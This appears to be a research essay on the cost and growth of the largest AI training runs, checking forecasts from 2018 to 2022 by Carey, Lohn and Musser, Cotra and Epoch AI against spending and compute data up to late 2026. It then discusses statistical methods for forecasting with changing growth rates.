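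Comparing these totals with one year's capital expenditure makes them look too large. A little under half of Meta's commitments are rent on data centers whose leases have not begun, and the payments run for up to 30 years. Spread evenly over 30 years, $400 billion is about $13 billion a year. A lease is in effect a loan from the supplier, who pays for the building upfront and recovers the money from the rent. Leasing lets Meta expand faster than its cash would allow, but Meta will still owe the rent if AI revenue disappoints, so spending can stay high for some time after the returns stop justifying it.

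### Total spending and a single run

Nearly all of this money goes to something other than the largest training run:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure by all companies, yearly rate in 2026 | almost $1 trillion |
| Amazon's capital expenditure, 2026 | $220 billion |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute, 2026 | $50 billion |
| Hardware used for the largest run, start of 2027 | $26 billion |
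| Amortized cost of the largest run, start of 2027 | $1 billion |

The last two rows extend the trends of Cottier and colleagues. The hardware figure is plausible. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of the leading AI supercomputer has roughly doubled every year, and extending their trend from Colossus gives $22 billion for the same date.

On these figures the largest run would take about 2 percent of OpenAI's compute budget. If the total budget stopped growing, raising that share to 20 percent would keep training costs on trend for only another 1.8 years.

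Confusing the cost of a training run with the price of its hardware can also make training look impossibly expensive. In October 2026 Deutsche Bank calculated a cost of $900 billion for a run of 10^30 FLOP, the amount it assumed an AI with general human-level abilities would need, but that money would buy hardware the developer would still own afterward. Finishing the run in four months would take 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 GW of power.

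Another estimate confirms that this is a construction cost. The research firm Bernstein estimates that building 1 GW of data center costs $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, according to the financial site 东方财富网 in *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). At that rate, 26 GW would cost between $900 billion and just over $1 trillion to build. By the amortization formula, hardware loses about 11 percent of its value in four months, so the run would cost slightly less than $100 billion, plus electricity.

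The $900 billion figure is the price of attempting the run several years early. Deutsche Bank expects that by 2030 the hardware could cost $200 billion and a single run about $20 billion. If performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, the hardware cost will fall from $900 billion to $200 billion in just under four years, so the bank's projection agrees with the recent trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run will reach 10^30 FLOP in the spring of 2030, which also fits the bank's date. Pilz and colleagues independently projected that the leading system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion. That is less than Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

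### The case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that money will run short. Nesov compares three generations of training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022. The frontier models of 2024 used around 100,000 H100s, in systems costing $4 billion to $5 billion. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 and to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. On these figures, computing speed rises 3.55-fold a year over the three generations, and cost rises 2.35-fold a year between the last two.

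If costs keep growing at that rate, the training system of 2028 will cost $140 billion and that of 2030 will cost $770 billion. Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone will pay for the 2030 one unless AI has become far more capable by then and a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, new systems can get faster only as chips deliver more performance per dollar, which he estimates improves 1.4-fold a year. Developers would then need another 22 years to repeat the increase of about 2,000-fold projected for 2022 to 2028.

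Construction plans give the 2028 figure some support. At Bernstein's prices, the 2.7 GW planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site by mid-2028 would cost $93 billion to $107 billion. Nesov's doubts about the $770 billion figure for 2030 are reasonable, because it is more than the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

The 22-year estimate is less certain. At the 49 percent yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years. One commenter on Nesov's post started from the supply of chips instead, with production growing 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold yearly growth and a wait of 17 years. Another commenter expected competition to remove most of Nvidia's profit margin, making data centers 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Someone replied that this saving can happen only once,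 so even a 60 percent reduction would shorten the wait by less than three years.

Growth would probably also slow more gradually than in Nesov's calculation, which follows the price of a complete new system. A developer that spends the same amount every year still adds new chips to its old ones. Suppose its spending has doubled every year while computing power per dollar has risen 1.4-fold a year, so that its total computing power has grown 2.8-fold a year. If spending then stays flat, chips keep improving at the same rate and none wear out, total computing power grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, then gradually approaches 1.4-fold growth a year. Training compute could follow the same path if the developer can use old and new chips together in one run.

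Total spending is much closer to a limit than spending on one run is. The four companies that Fitzgerald tracks spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. If the five largest companies' spending kept growing at that rate from 2.5 percent of US GDP, it would pass the railroads' 6 percent in 2028. US GDP isn't a strict limit, because these companies have customers and lenders all over the world. But three or four more years at that pace after 2028 would bring their spending to the level of the whole US war effort in 1944, which Tunguz gives as 37.8 percent of GDP.

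Deutsche Bank expects the five companies to spend more than $1 trillion a year by around 2030. If they only just exceed that amount, their spending will have grown by about 6 percent a year from 2026. If each dollar also buys 49 percent more computing power each year, the computing power they buy would grow 1.6-fold a year, much slower than the recent 2.5-fold a year for the chip market as a whole.

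The bank's earlier record is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates. In September 2025 its analysts warned that technology spending would not "remain parabolic" (Edwards 2025, *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes ‘parabolic’*), but spending grew faster over the next year than it had in 2025. Such warnings are almost certainly right that the growth will end, but they are little help in predicting when. In *The AI boom and its risks*, Commerzbank's economists Weidensteiner and Balz (2026) predicted more modestly in July that the scale of investment increases the risk of a bubble, but that the boom will probably continue for the time being.

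### Can revenue or economic growth raise the limit?

Even if AI makes the economy grow much faster, as is often argued, training costs would reach a limit set as a share of GDP only slightly later. Suppose a run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If US GDP is $32 trillion and grows 3 percent a year, the cost of a run reaches 1 percent of GDP in 4.7 years. If GDP instead grows 30 percent a year, far faster than it ever has, this takes 5.8 years. Carey similarly argued that the trend of his time could last much more than a decade only if economic output began growing tenfold a year.

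There is also little sign of such growth yet. Jim Reid, head of macroeconomic research at Deutsche Bank's research institute, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains economists are waiting for are probably years away.

Revenue can raise the limit on spending much sooner, because AI companies can take a larger share of the economy even if it grows at its normal pace. If the industry invests $1 trillion every year, it must eventually take in at least that much, plus its running costs. Revenue of $200 billion would have to grow fivefold, which would take about 15 months at the growth rate since 2022, or 2.3 years if it doubles annually. The gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the hardware earns income that isn't counted as AI revenue. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to choose advertisements and posts.

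The investment of 2026 could pay for itself even if AI revenue grows considerably more slowly than it has. This is a strong reason not to treat today's spending as a ceiling, but a much weaker reason to expect the growth to last into the 2030s. Recovering $7 trillion of investment in 2029 would take revenue equal to more than a fifth of US GDP, and each further year at the same pace would multiply the required revenue by 2.7. Epoch AI concludes that growth this fast would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically. Even without that acceleration, it does not expect progress to stop, because chips would still improve and developers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

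### Deliberate delays

Developers may also train less than they can afford. For example, a company might postpone a run by six weeks to improve its security, which a forecast based on its revenue would not predict.

A single delay at one company hardly affects the growth of the largest runs, because its competitors can continue. A rule that applied to every developer would matter more. If developers trained one new frontier model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, a mandatory safety review that added six weeks to every cycle would slow the growth of training compute from fivefold to 4.2-fold a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,400-fold instead of 3,100-fold. Governments could also speed up growth by pooling their country's chips for a single run. Berg and Ho estimate that such a national project could put training compute about two years ahead of its trend.

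## The forecasts compared with one another and with the record to 2026

Most predictions about spending in 2030 are still untestable, but there are now four to eight years of data against which to check the four works published between 2018 and 2022. Their main assumptions were:

| | Carey (2018) | Lohn and Musser (2022) | Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Cotra (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How long can anyone afford the trend? | When must the trend break? | How fast has compute grown? | When can someone afford to train transformative AI? |
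| Starting point | AlphaGo Zero, $10 million | Hypothetical run at the end of 2021, $450 million | 123 past systems | $1 billion run in 2025 |
| Doubling time of compute | 3.5 months | 3.4 months | 5.7 months (regular-scale), 9.9 months (large-scale) | 13 months after 2025 |
| Price of compute | Falls tenfold every 4 or 12 years | Constant, or halves every 2 to 4 years | No assumption | Halves every 2.5 years |
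| Limit | $20 billion (companies), $200 billion (US government) | US GDP, world supply of chips | None | 1 percent of GDP |
| Conclusion | Trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years | Trend ends within 2 to 3 years, and progress relies more on algorithms | Large models have followed their own trend since 2015 | Median date of 2050 |

Carey's forecast and Lohn and Musser's agree closely because both used OpenAI's growth rate. With the arithmetic corrected, Carey's projected cost reaches $200 billion between early 2023 and early 2024. Lohn and Musser's projection reaches it in mid-2024.

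### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the cost of the largest run starts at GPT-3's $4.6 million in mid-2020, prices stay constant and US GDP stays at $23 trillion. GDP is then 5 million times the starting cost, which is 22.3 doublings. At 5.7 months each, they take 10.6 years, so the cost passes GDP in early 2031. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Cost passes the limit | Shift |
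|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every 3.4 months | Autumn 2026 | 4.3 years earlier |
| Compute doubles every 9.9 months | Late 2038 | 7.8 years later |
| The limit is 1 percent of GDP | Late 2027 | 3.2 years earlier |
| The price of compute halves every 2.5 years | Mid-2033 | 2.5 years later |
| GPT-3 cost $1.65 million | Autumn 2031 | 8 months later |

The projected date when the cost reaches the limit shifts by 12 years depending on which published growth rate is used, by about three years if the limit changes a hundredfold, and by less than a year depending on which estimate of GPT-3's cost is used. Lohn and Musser started from a hypothetical $450 million training run and got June 2026, four months before the date in the first row, so their choice of starting point made little difference.

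Cotra's forecast differs more because she projected spending directly. A cost that doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 would reach $23 trillion in 2054, but it would reach her ceiling long before then.

### The trend lines and actual models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, has replaced Grok 4 as the model with the largest publicly estimated training run. It took nearly 10^27 FLOP, over 50 million times as much as GPT-1 in 2018, according to Epoch AI estimates charted by the New York Times and reported in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Google and Anthropic may have trained something larger without disclosing it.

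The next table compares four models with three trend lines. The 3.4-month line is the one Lohn and Musser extended, and it stands at just over one million petaFLOP/s-days at the end of 2021. The other two start from 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, where Sevilla and colleagues' large-scale trend ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the calculation uses the estimate of 10^27 FLOP and the date it appeared, mid-October 2026.

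| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 3.4-month line | 5.7-month line | 9.9-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 80 times too high | 5 times too low | 10 times too low |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 200 times too high | 4 times too low | 13 times too low |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 times too high | 4 times too low | 35 times too low |
| GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | 10^27 | 10,000 times too high | 1.3 times too low | 24 times too low |

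The 3.4-month line was already 5.5 times too high for GPT-3, and its error is now too large for any plausible mistake in the compute estimates to explain. The 9.9-month line was too low, even though it came from 16 large-scale models, the group that should have been most relevant to later frontier models. Even the fastest rate in its 95 percent interval, a doubling every 7.7 months, underestimates Grok 4's compute by a factor of 15. Sevilla and colleagues were describing past growth, so this counts against extrapolating their result more than against the result itself.

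The 5.7-month line did best, but nobody proposed it as a forecast. It applies the growth rate of ordinary models to the compute level of the largest ones. Its near-perfect match in the last row is also partly due to a recent slowdown among the known runs, as compute only doubled in the 15 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Fivefold yearly growth over those 15 months would have brought the largest run to almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

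How fast compute has grown up to GPT-6 Astra depends greatly on the model one starts from:

| Starting model | Doubling time to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | 3.9 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7.7 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 15 months |

GPT-1 was a small model for its time, so someone who looked only at OpenAI's GPT models might conclude that growth had hardly slowed from its 2018 pace. The last row is no more reliable, because each estimate could be off by a factor of three, and Info Data's description suggests that the GPT-6 Astra figure may cover only pre-training. Epoch AI fits a line through the five largest language models at each date, and in November 2026 it still put growth at fivefold a year.

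In October 2026, that growth estimate looked high against OpenAI's newest model, but Epoch AI's older projection of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 was still achievable. Reaching it from 10^27 FLOP would require training compute to grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, about the average rate from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra.

### What the largest runs cost

The cost of the newest runs can be roughly estimated from their hardware. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit formats, so Grok 4 would have taken 170 million to 350 million chip-hours. At the late-2025 one-year contract price of $1.70 per chip-hour, that comes to $300 million to $600 million. The amortization formula gives $200 million to $400 million, including energy. If xAI used all of Colossus, the hardware cost $7 billion.

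OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, the first time it had trained on that many, its president Greg Brockman said in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them would take two to four months to perform 10^27 FLOP. Nesov's figures for OpenAI's Abilene site imply that a complete system costs about $55,000 per chip.

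| | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $40 million | $200 million to $400 million | $200 million to $400 million |
| Rental cost | about $80 million | $300 million to $600 million | $750 million to $1.5 billion |
| Acquisition cost | $800 million | $7 billion | $5.5 billion |

The rental cost estimate for GPT-6 Astra is too high for a customer of OpenAI's size because it uses the median on-demand price in November 2026, $5.45 an hour. By the other two measures, the largest known run in 2026 cost about the same as the largest in 2025 but used twice the compute, which was possible because Blackwell chips do more computation per dollar.

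Cottier and colleagues' trend put the amortized cost of the largest publicly announced run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-6 Astra cost less than half of that by this estimate, so the projection will probably be somewhat too high unless another company announces a much more expensive run. It is too early to check Heim's warning that the hardware for a single run could cost more than US GDP in the mid-2030s. Heim assumed that costs would keep growing at their old pace, but the acquisition costs of Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra do not fit that pace.

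Nesov expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, PC Gamer reported plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, so the system Nesov described was arriving too late for that model.

### The end of the 3.4-month trend

Carey was right that the trend would end within his limits, and so was *On AI and Compute*. Brockman was wrong to predict that it would continue for five more years. By March 2023, shortly before those five years were up, GPT-4 was 80-fold below the trend line.

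The forecasts were correct, but that does not confirm the reasoning behind them. Carey thought companies could keep up with the trend until an experiment cost $20 billion. GPT-3 was already below the trend at $4.6 million, less than 1/4,000 of that amount. If Lyzhov was right about when the trend stopped, it ended before Carey wrote and long before companies ran out of money. Carey's dates were safe upper bounds on when the trend would end, but they were little help in predicting how compute would change over the next few years.

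Carey's compute milestones are a more informative comparison. By his median estimate, simulating a human brain for 18 years takes 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend would have reached this within about three and a half years of his forecast. Grok 4 came just short of it after seven years, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded it a year later. The end of the fast trend therefore delayed this milestone by four to five years. His next milestone, simulating a brain for as long as it would take to play AlphaGo Zero's games, needs about 16 times as much compute. With fivefold yearly growth from GPT-6 Astra, the largest training run would reach that amount in early 2028.

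Lohn and Musser were also right that the trend would break by 2024. They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13.25 billion, the cost of the entire search for the Higgs boson, on one model. They have been right about this too, since even the full purchase price of the hardware for Grok 4 or GPT-6 Astra was at most about half that. They also warned that the price of computation might rise when demand exceeded supply, and GPU rents rose for that reason in 2026.

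### The expected turn away from compute

Lohn and Musser's prediction about what would come next was less accurate. They expected progress to depend less on adding compute and more on better algorithms and specialized methods. *Summary of Scaling AI*, published later by their research center, CSET, still found that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing and that the compute used for them was growing more slowly.

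Compute did grow more slowly than in the 2010s, but developers kept buying far more of it. GPT-6 Astra used over 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that multiplies it by almost 120 in four years. The difficulty of coordinating many processors did not stop this growth either. Lohn and Musser had cited a model trained on 4,480 GPUs to show how hard coordination was becoming, and OpenAI has since used more than 20 times as many.

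Their expectation looked better at times. For some time after GPT-4, developers released few much larger models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI attributed this to a shortage of chips, not a loss of interest. A very large run would probably have tied up half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Josh You considered it unrealistic to release a model 100 times larger every two years, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. That is almost exactly the growth rate OpenAI reported in 2018. A 100-fold increase every three years would require growth of 4.6 times a year, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

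GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which makes it another apparent exception, but the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A smaller final run therefore doesn't mean that a company has cut back on compute.

Lohn and Musser were partly right about algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms supply 41 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Under OpenAI's old compute trend and the rate of algorithmic progress measured on AlexNet, they supplied 18 percent. Algorithms have become much more important, but companies used them together with more compute to build more capable general-purpose models. Anyone who followed advice to put talent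 ahead of computing budgets would have missed most of what the leading companies were doing.

### One billion dollars or 35 million

Cotra's $1 billion was a forecast for 2025, and the superforecasters' $35 million was one for the end of 2024. GPT-4 gives a lower bound for the superforecasters' question, which also counted unreleased models, and Grok 4 is the best available test of Cotra's figure:

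| Measure | GPT-4, compared with $35 million | Grok 4, compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 1.1 times | 0.2 to 0.4 times |
| Rental | 2.3 times | 0.3 to 0.6 times |
| Acquisition | 23 times | 7 times |

Rental cost is the fairest measure of Cotra's forecast, because she priced computation by the hour. By that measure, her $1 billion was about two to three times too high, and her conservative alternative of $300 million was at the low end of the estimated cost. By acquisition cost, her forecast was too low by a factor of seven. She suggested that companies might keep their most expensive runs secret, so one could have cost $1 billion, but there is no evidence of such a run.

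The superforecasters' starting figure looks reasonable if measured by amortized cost, though it was already too low almost two years before the deadline. Their growth rate was a far bigger mistake. In 2022 they expected the cost to reach about $300 million in 2050, but Grok 4 cost about that much in 2025.

### Which of Cotra's inputs was wrong?

Cotra's price and spending figures together imply a forecast of training compute that came closer to the record than any other from the period. At $1 billion and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the largest run of 2025 would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26. The implied compute then grows 1.9-fold a year, reaching roughly 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, when the estimate for GPT-6 Astra was just under 10^27.

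This was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. At 2025 rents, a dollar spent on Grok 4 bought roughly 10^18 FLOP, two to four times what she had assumed in 2020, but spending was lower than she expected by a similar factor. When she raised her estimate to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2022 without lowering her spending forecast to match, the implied compute for 2025 rose to almost eight times Grok 4's. Hadshar expected the 2022 figure to prove more accurate than the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17. The superforecasters were closer when measured by rental prices, though the two errors are about equal when measured by amortized cost.

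Price-performance has grown faster than every forecast assumed. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Cotra assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years, Barnett about 3.5, the superforecasters 4.1, and Lohn and Musser 4 in their main case. Lohn and Musser used prices for 32-bit arithmetic, in which the A100 offered only 5 percent more speed per dollar than the V100. Cotra considered the formats developers use for training and put the A100's advantage at two to three times. Barnett's forecast was for the next few decades, so three years of faster growth do not refute it.

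In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the writer Scott Alexander gives a different account of where Cotra went wrong. He draws on a 2025 report card in which John Croxton compared Epoch AI's data and projections with the inputs of Tom Davidson's later model, from 2023. That model added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

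The first and last columns below show his figures for yearly growth. The compute figure in the first column is the total divided by the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The middle column uses Cotra's own curves after 2025.

| | Expected, according to Alexander | Cotra's curves after 2025 | Croxton's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
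| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 2.4 times | 10.7 times |

On Alexander's figures, algorithms account for 77 percent of the shortfall in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Against Cotra's curves after 2025, their share falls to 56 percent, and compute accounts for the rest. His verdict on spending fits the years up to 2025, for which she forecast fourfold annual growth, but not the years after. For those she forecast 1.4-fold growth, while Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year.

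Alexander also says that both forecasters ignored the growing length of training runs. This criticism makes sense if spending means buying chips and data centers, as it does in his comparison. But Cotra forecast the cost of a single run with chips priced by the hour, so her spending figure already included run length.

Alexander is clearly right that algorithmic efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy savings, than on old benchmarks like AlexNet, Cotra's main evidence. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already pointed out that the evidence for Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was thin, though only as an aside in an argument about Moore's law. With Croxton's figures, Davidson's model gives a median date of 2030. Hadshar reports that Cotra's original model gave about an 8 percent chance of affordable transformative AI by then.

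For the cost of training, however, this was her least important mistake, because algorithmic efficiency does not affect the price of a run. Her spending curve matters much more, and it is only now being properly tested. It reaches $5.7 billion in 2030, whereas the median projection Sevilla described to Meyer in 2024 was $140 billion. The known runs of 2025 and 2026 fit Cotra's slower growth better, but OpenAI's next model could change that. A run on 400,000 GPUs that lasted as long as GPT-6 Astra's would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which her original curves do not reach until early 2029.

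## Forecasting methods that let the growth rate change

None of the four works gave a probability range for training compute in a later year. For a forecaster who expects the growth rate to change, the easiest improvement is to keep the trend line and calculate how fast its error grows.

### How quickly errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made this calculation for the cost of technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. They describe the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

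this year's value = last year's value + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate in a random walk because each one shifts the starting point for all later years, whereas a forecaster who fits an ordinary trend line expects the next value after an unusual year to be back on the line.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects τ years ahead. The shocks of those τ years add K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also somewhat wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is

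variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.3 orders of magnitude and the forecaster has six past changes and is forecasting five years ahead. The variance is 0.09 × (5 + 25/6) = 0.825, so the standard deviation is 0.91. A 90 percent band extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.49 orders of magnitude (a factor of 31), in each direction. If the forecaster has to estimate K from the same six changes, Student's t distribution replaces the normal distribution, and its fatter tails widen the band to a factor of 68 in each direction.

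| Years ahead | 90 percent band, K known | 90 percent band, K estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 times either way | 4.5 times either way |
| 2 | 6.4 times | 9.7 times |
| 5 | 31 times | 68 times |
| 10 | 350 times | 1,300 times |

A K of 0.3 is high for most technologies but not for one that changes this fast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is 0.14 for hard drives and 0.36 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology. The same method gives a K of about 0.23 for the known models from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. That would narrow the five-year band to a factor of 14, but the estimate is based on only five models.

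Even a factor of 14 is much wider than the usual published interval. Epoch AI's range of four to six times a year compounds to between 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years, or roughly a factor of three on either side of the central estimate. That range covers uncertainty about the average growth rate since 2020, but not changes in growth after the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past date, used only the latest six years of costs available then, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good years tended to follow good years, and with the correlation that best matched their data, the 31-fold band in the example widens to about 80-fold.

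### When the drift itself changes

The random walk has a constant drift, so it cannot represent a structural break, a lasting change in the growth rate. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to twofold a year right after a forecast, the forecast would be about 100 times too high after five years and 10,000 times too high after ten. A longer history normally makes the drift estimate more accurate, but data from before a break only make the forecaster more confident in a rate that no longer holds.

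Chip sales had such a break recently. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived, and 2.5-fold per year after that. Extrapolating the 2023 rate would have produced a forecast for late 2026 that was more than ten times too high.

Farmer and Lafond also found several breaks in their cost data, but concluded that they were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. This is much more reassuring for forecasts of chip prices than for forecasts of training compute. Solar panels can get 10 percent cheaper every year for decades without using up a limited resource. Fivefold growth in compute takes a rising share of the world's chips and money, so a break has to come eventually.

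Some breaks in the growth trend are partly foreseeable, such as the one Epoch AI expects around 2027 if training runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate with more chips. Others come from changes in developers' priorities. Transformer reports that AI companies have put a lot of compute into experiments on training methods before committing to very large runs. Forecasters could not have predicted that choice from limits on chips or money.

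### Exponential or S-shaped?

Growth toward a ceiling often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first:

S-curve = exponential ÷ (1 + exponential ÷ ceiling)

It follows that the percentage by which the S-curve falls short of the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, it is 1 percent lower, and at half the ceiling, it is 50 percent lower. The table shows an exponential that passes 10^27 FLOP today and grows fivefold a year, next to an S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of 10^29 FLOP:

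| Years from today | Exponential (FLOP) | S-curve (FLOP) | S-curve's growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 9.9 × 10^26 | 5.0 times |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 4.2 times |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 5.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^29 | 8.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^30 | 9.7 × 10^28 | 1.1 times |

Today the curves differ by 1 percent, and after three years they differ by only a factor of 2.3. Even a good estimate of a model's training compute can be off by a factor of three, so someone watching individual models might not be sure of the slowdown until the fourth year, when growth has already dropped to 1.6-fold. Averaging over several models would help a little.

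The ceiling of an S-curve fitted to the data is very sensitive to errors in the compute estimates, so a forecaster has to get the ceiling from somewhere else, such as estimates of power, chips or money. Estimated training compute only doubled in the 15 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. If early growth is fivefold a year, the S-curve through those two points has a ceiling of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, less than 20 percent above GPT-6 Astra's compute. If GPT-6 Astra took three times as much compute as estimated, the ceiling is 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, and if it took 3.7 times as much, there is no ceiling.

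### A probability for when fast growth ends

In 2022, Epoch AI published a projection using the same data as Sevilla and colleagues, in which training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months since. Epoch AI assumed that growth would eventually return to the older rate, which is close to Moore's law, and the main unknown was when this would happen.

To estimate how long the fast growth could last, Epoch AI repeated Carey's affordability calculation with the 6-month doubling time and three sets of assumptions about hardware:

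| Scenario | Price of compute falls tenfold every | Extra time from specialized hardware | Fast growth continues for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Very little | 8 years | 75 percent |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 years | 12 years | 20 percent |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 years | 18 years | 5 percent |

Epoch AI spread each scenario out into a range of dates and combined the three using the weights, which were its own best guesses. It then simulated 10,000 paths. For each one it drew a reversion date R and re-estimated both growth rates from a random resample of the data. Growth slides from the fast rate to the slow one, with the weight on the fast rate in year t given by

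w = e^(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²))

Epoch AI describes w as equal to one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61. Compute would then still be doubling every 9.6 months at that date, compared with 11 months at one half. The projected training compute of the largest model was:

| Year | Median (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
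| 2030 | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^34 |
| 2050 | 2 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^31 to 7 × 10^38 |

The median grows 3.6-fold a year in the late 2020s, 2.4-fold in the 2030s and 1.9-fold in the 2040s. Even in the 2070s it doubles every 14 months, so growth never slows back to the 20-month rate. Epoch AI stressed that these were projections of past trends and not its best guess about the future.

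Training compute has so far grown somewhat faster than projected. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the top of the projected range for 2025. The projected median for October 2026 was roughly 4 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on whether the 2025 figure refers to the start or the middle of that year. GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP is a little above that median but within the projected range.

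The 2025 range was probably too narrow because every simulated path was smooth. Epoch AI varied the growth rates and the reversion date but added no shocks for individual models. With K = 0.3, three years of random-walk shocks alone would give a two-standard-deviation range extending a factor of 11 in each direction.

The weights matter far more for forecasts of later decades. One more year of fast growth makes compute 2.6 times as high in every year after the slowdown. If fast growth ended abruptly after 18 years instead of 8, compute after the slowdown would be about 16,000 times as high. Like Carey's dates, the three durations are only upper bounds set by what someone could afford.

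### Giving every input a range

A Monte Carlo model replaces each fixed input with a probability distribution. The computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the forecast. Using distributions addresses Barnett's complaint that Cotra used single values for spending and prices.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 does this for the date of transformative AI, and one part of it forecasts spending. It starts with a training run of $61 million in 2023 and draws a growth rate and a spending limit. The limit is a share of world output, with an 80 percent interval of 0.0137 to 1.46 percent, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. Spending then bends toward the limit:

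spending = limit × (1 − e^(−unlimited spending ÷ limit))

Unlimited spending is the amount that exponential growth alone would produce. When this amount reaches a tenth of the limit, the formula lowers it by 5 percent, and when it equals the limit, actual spending is 63 percent of the limit.

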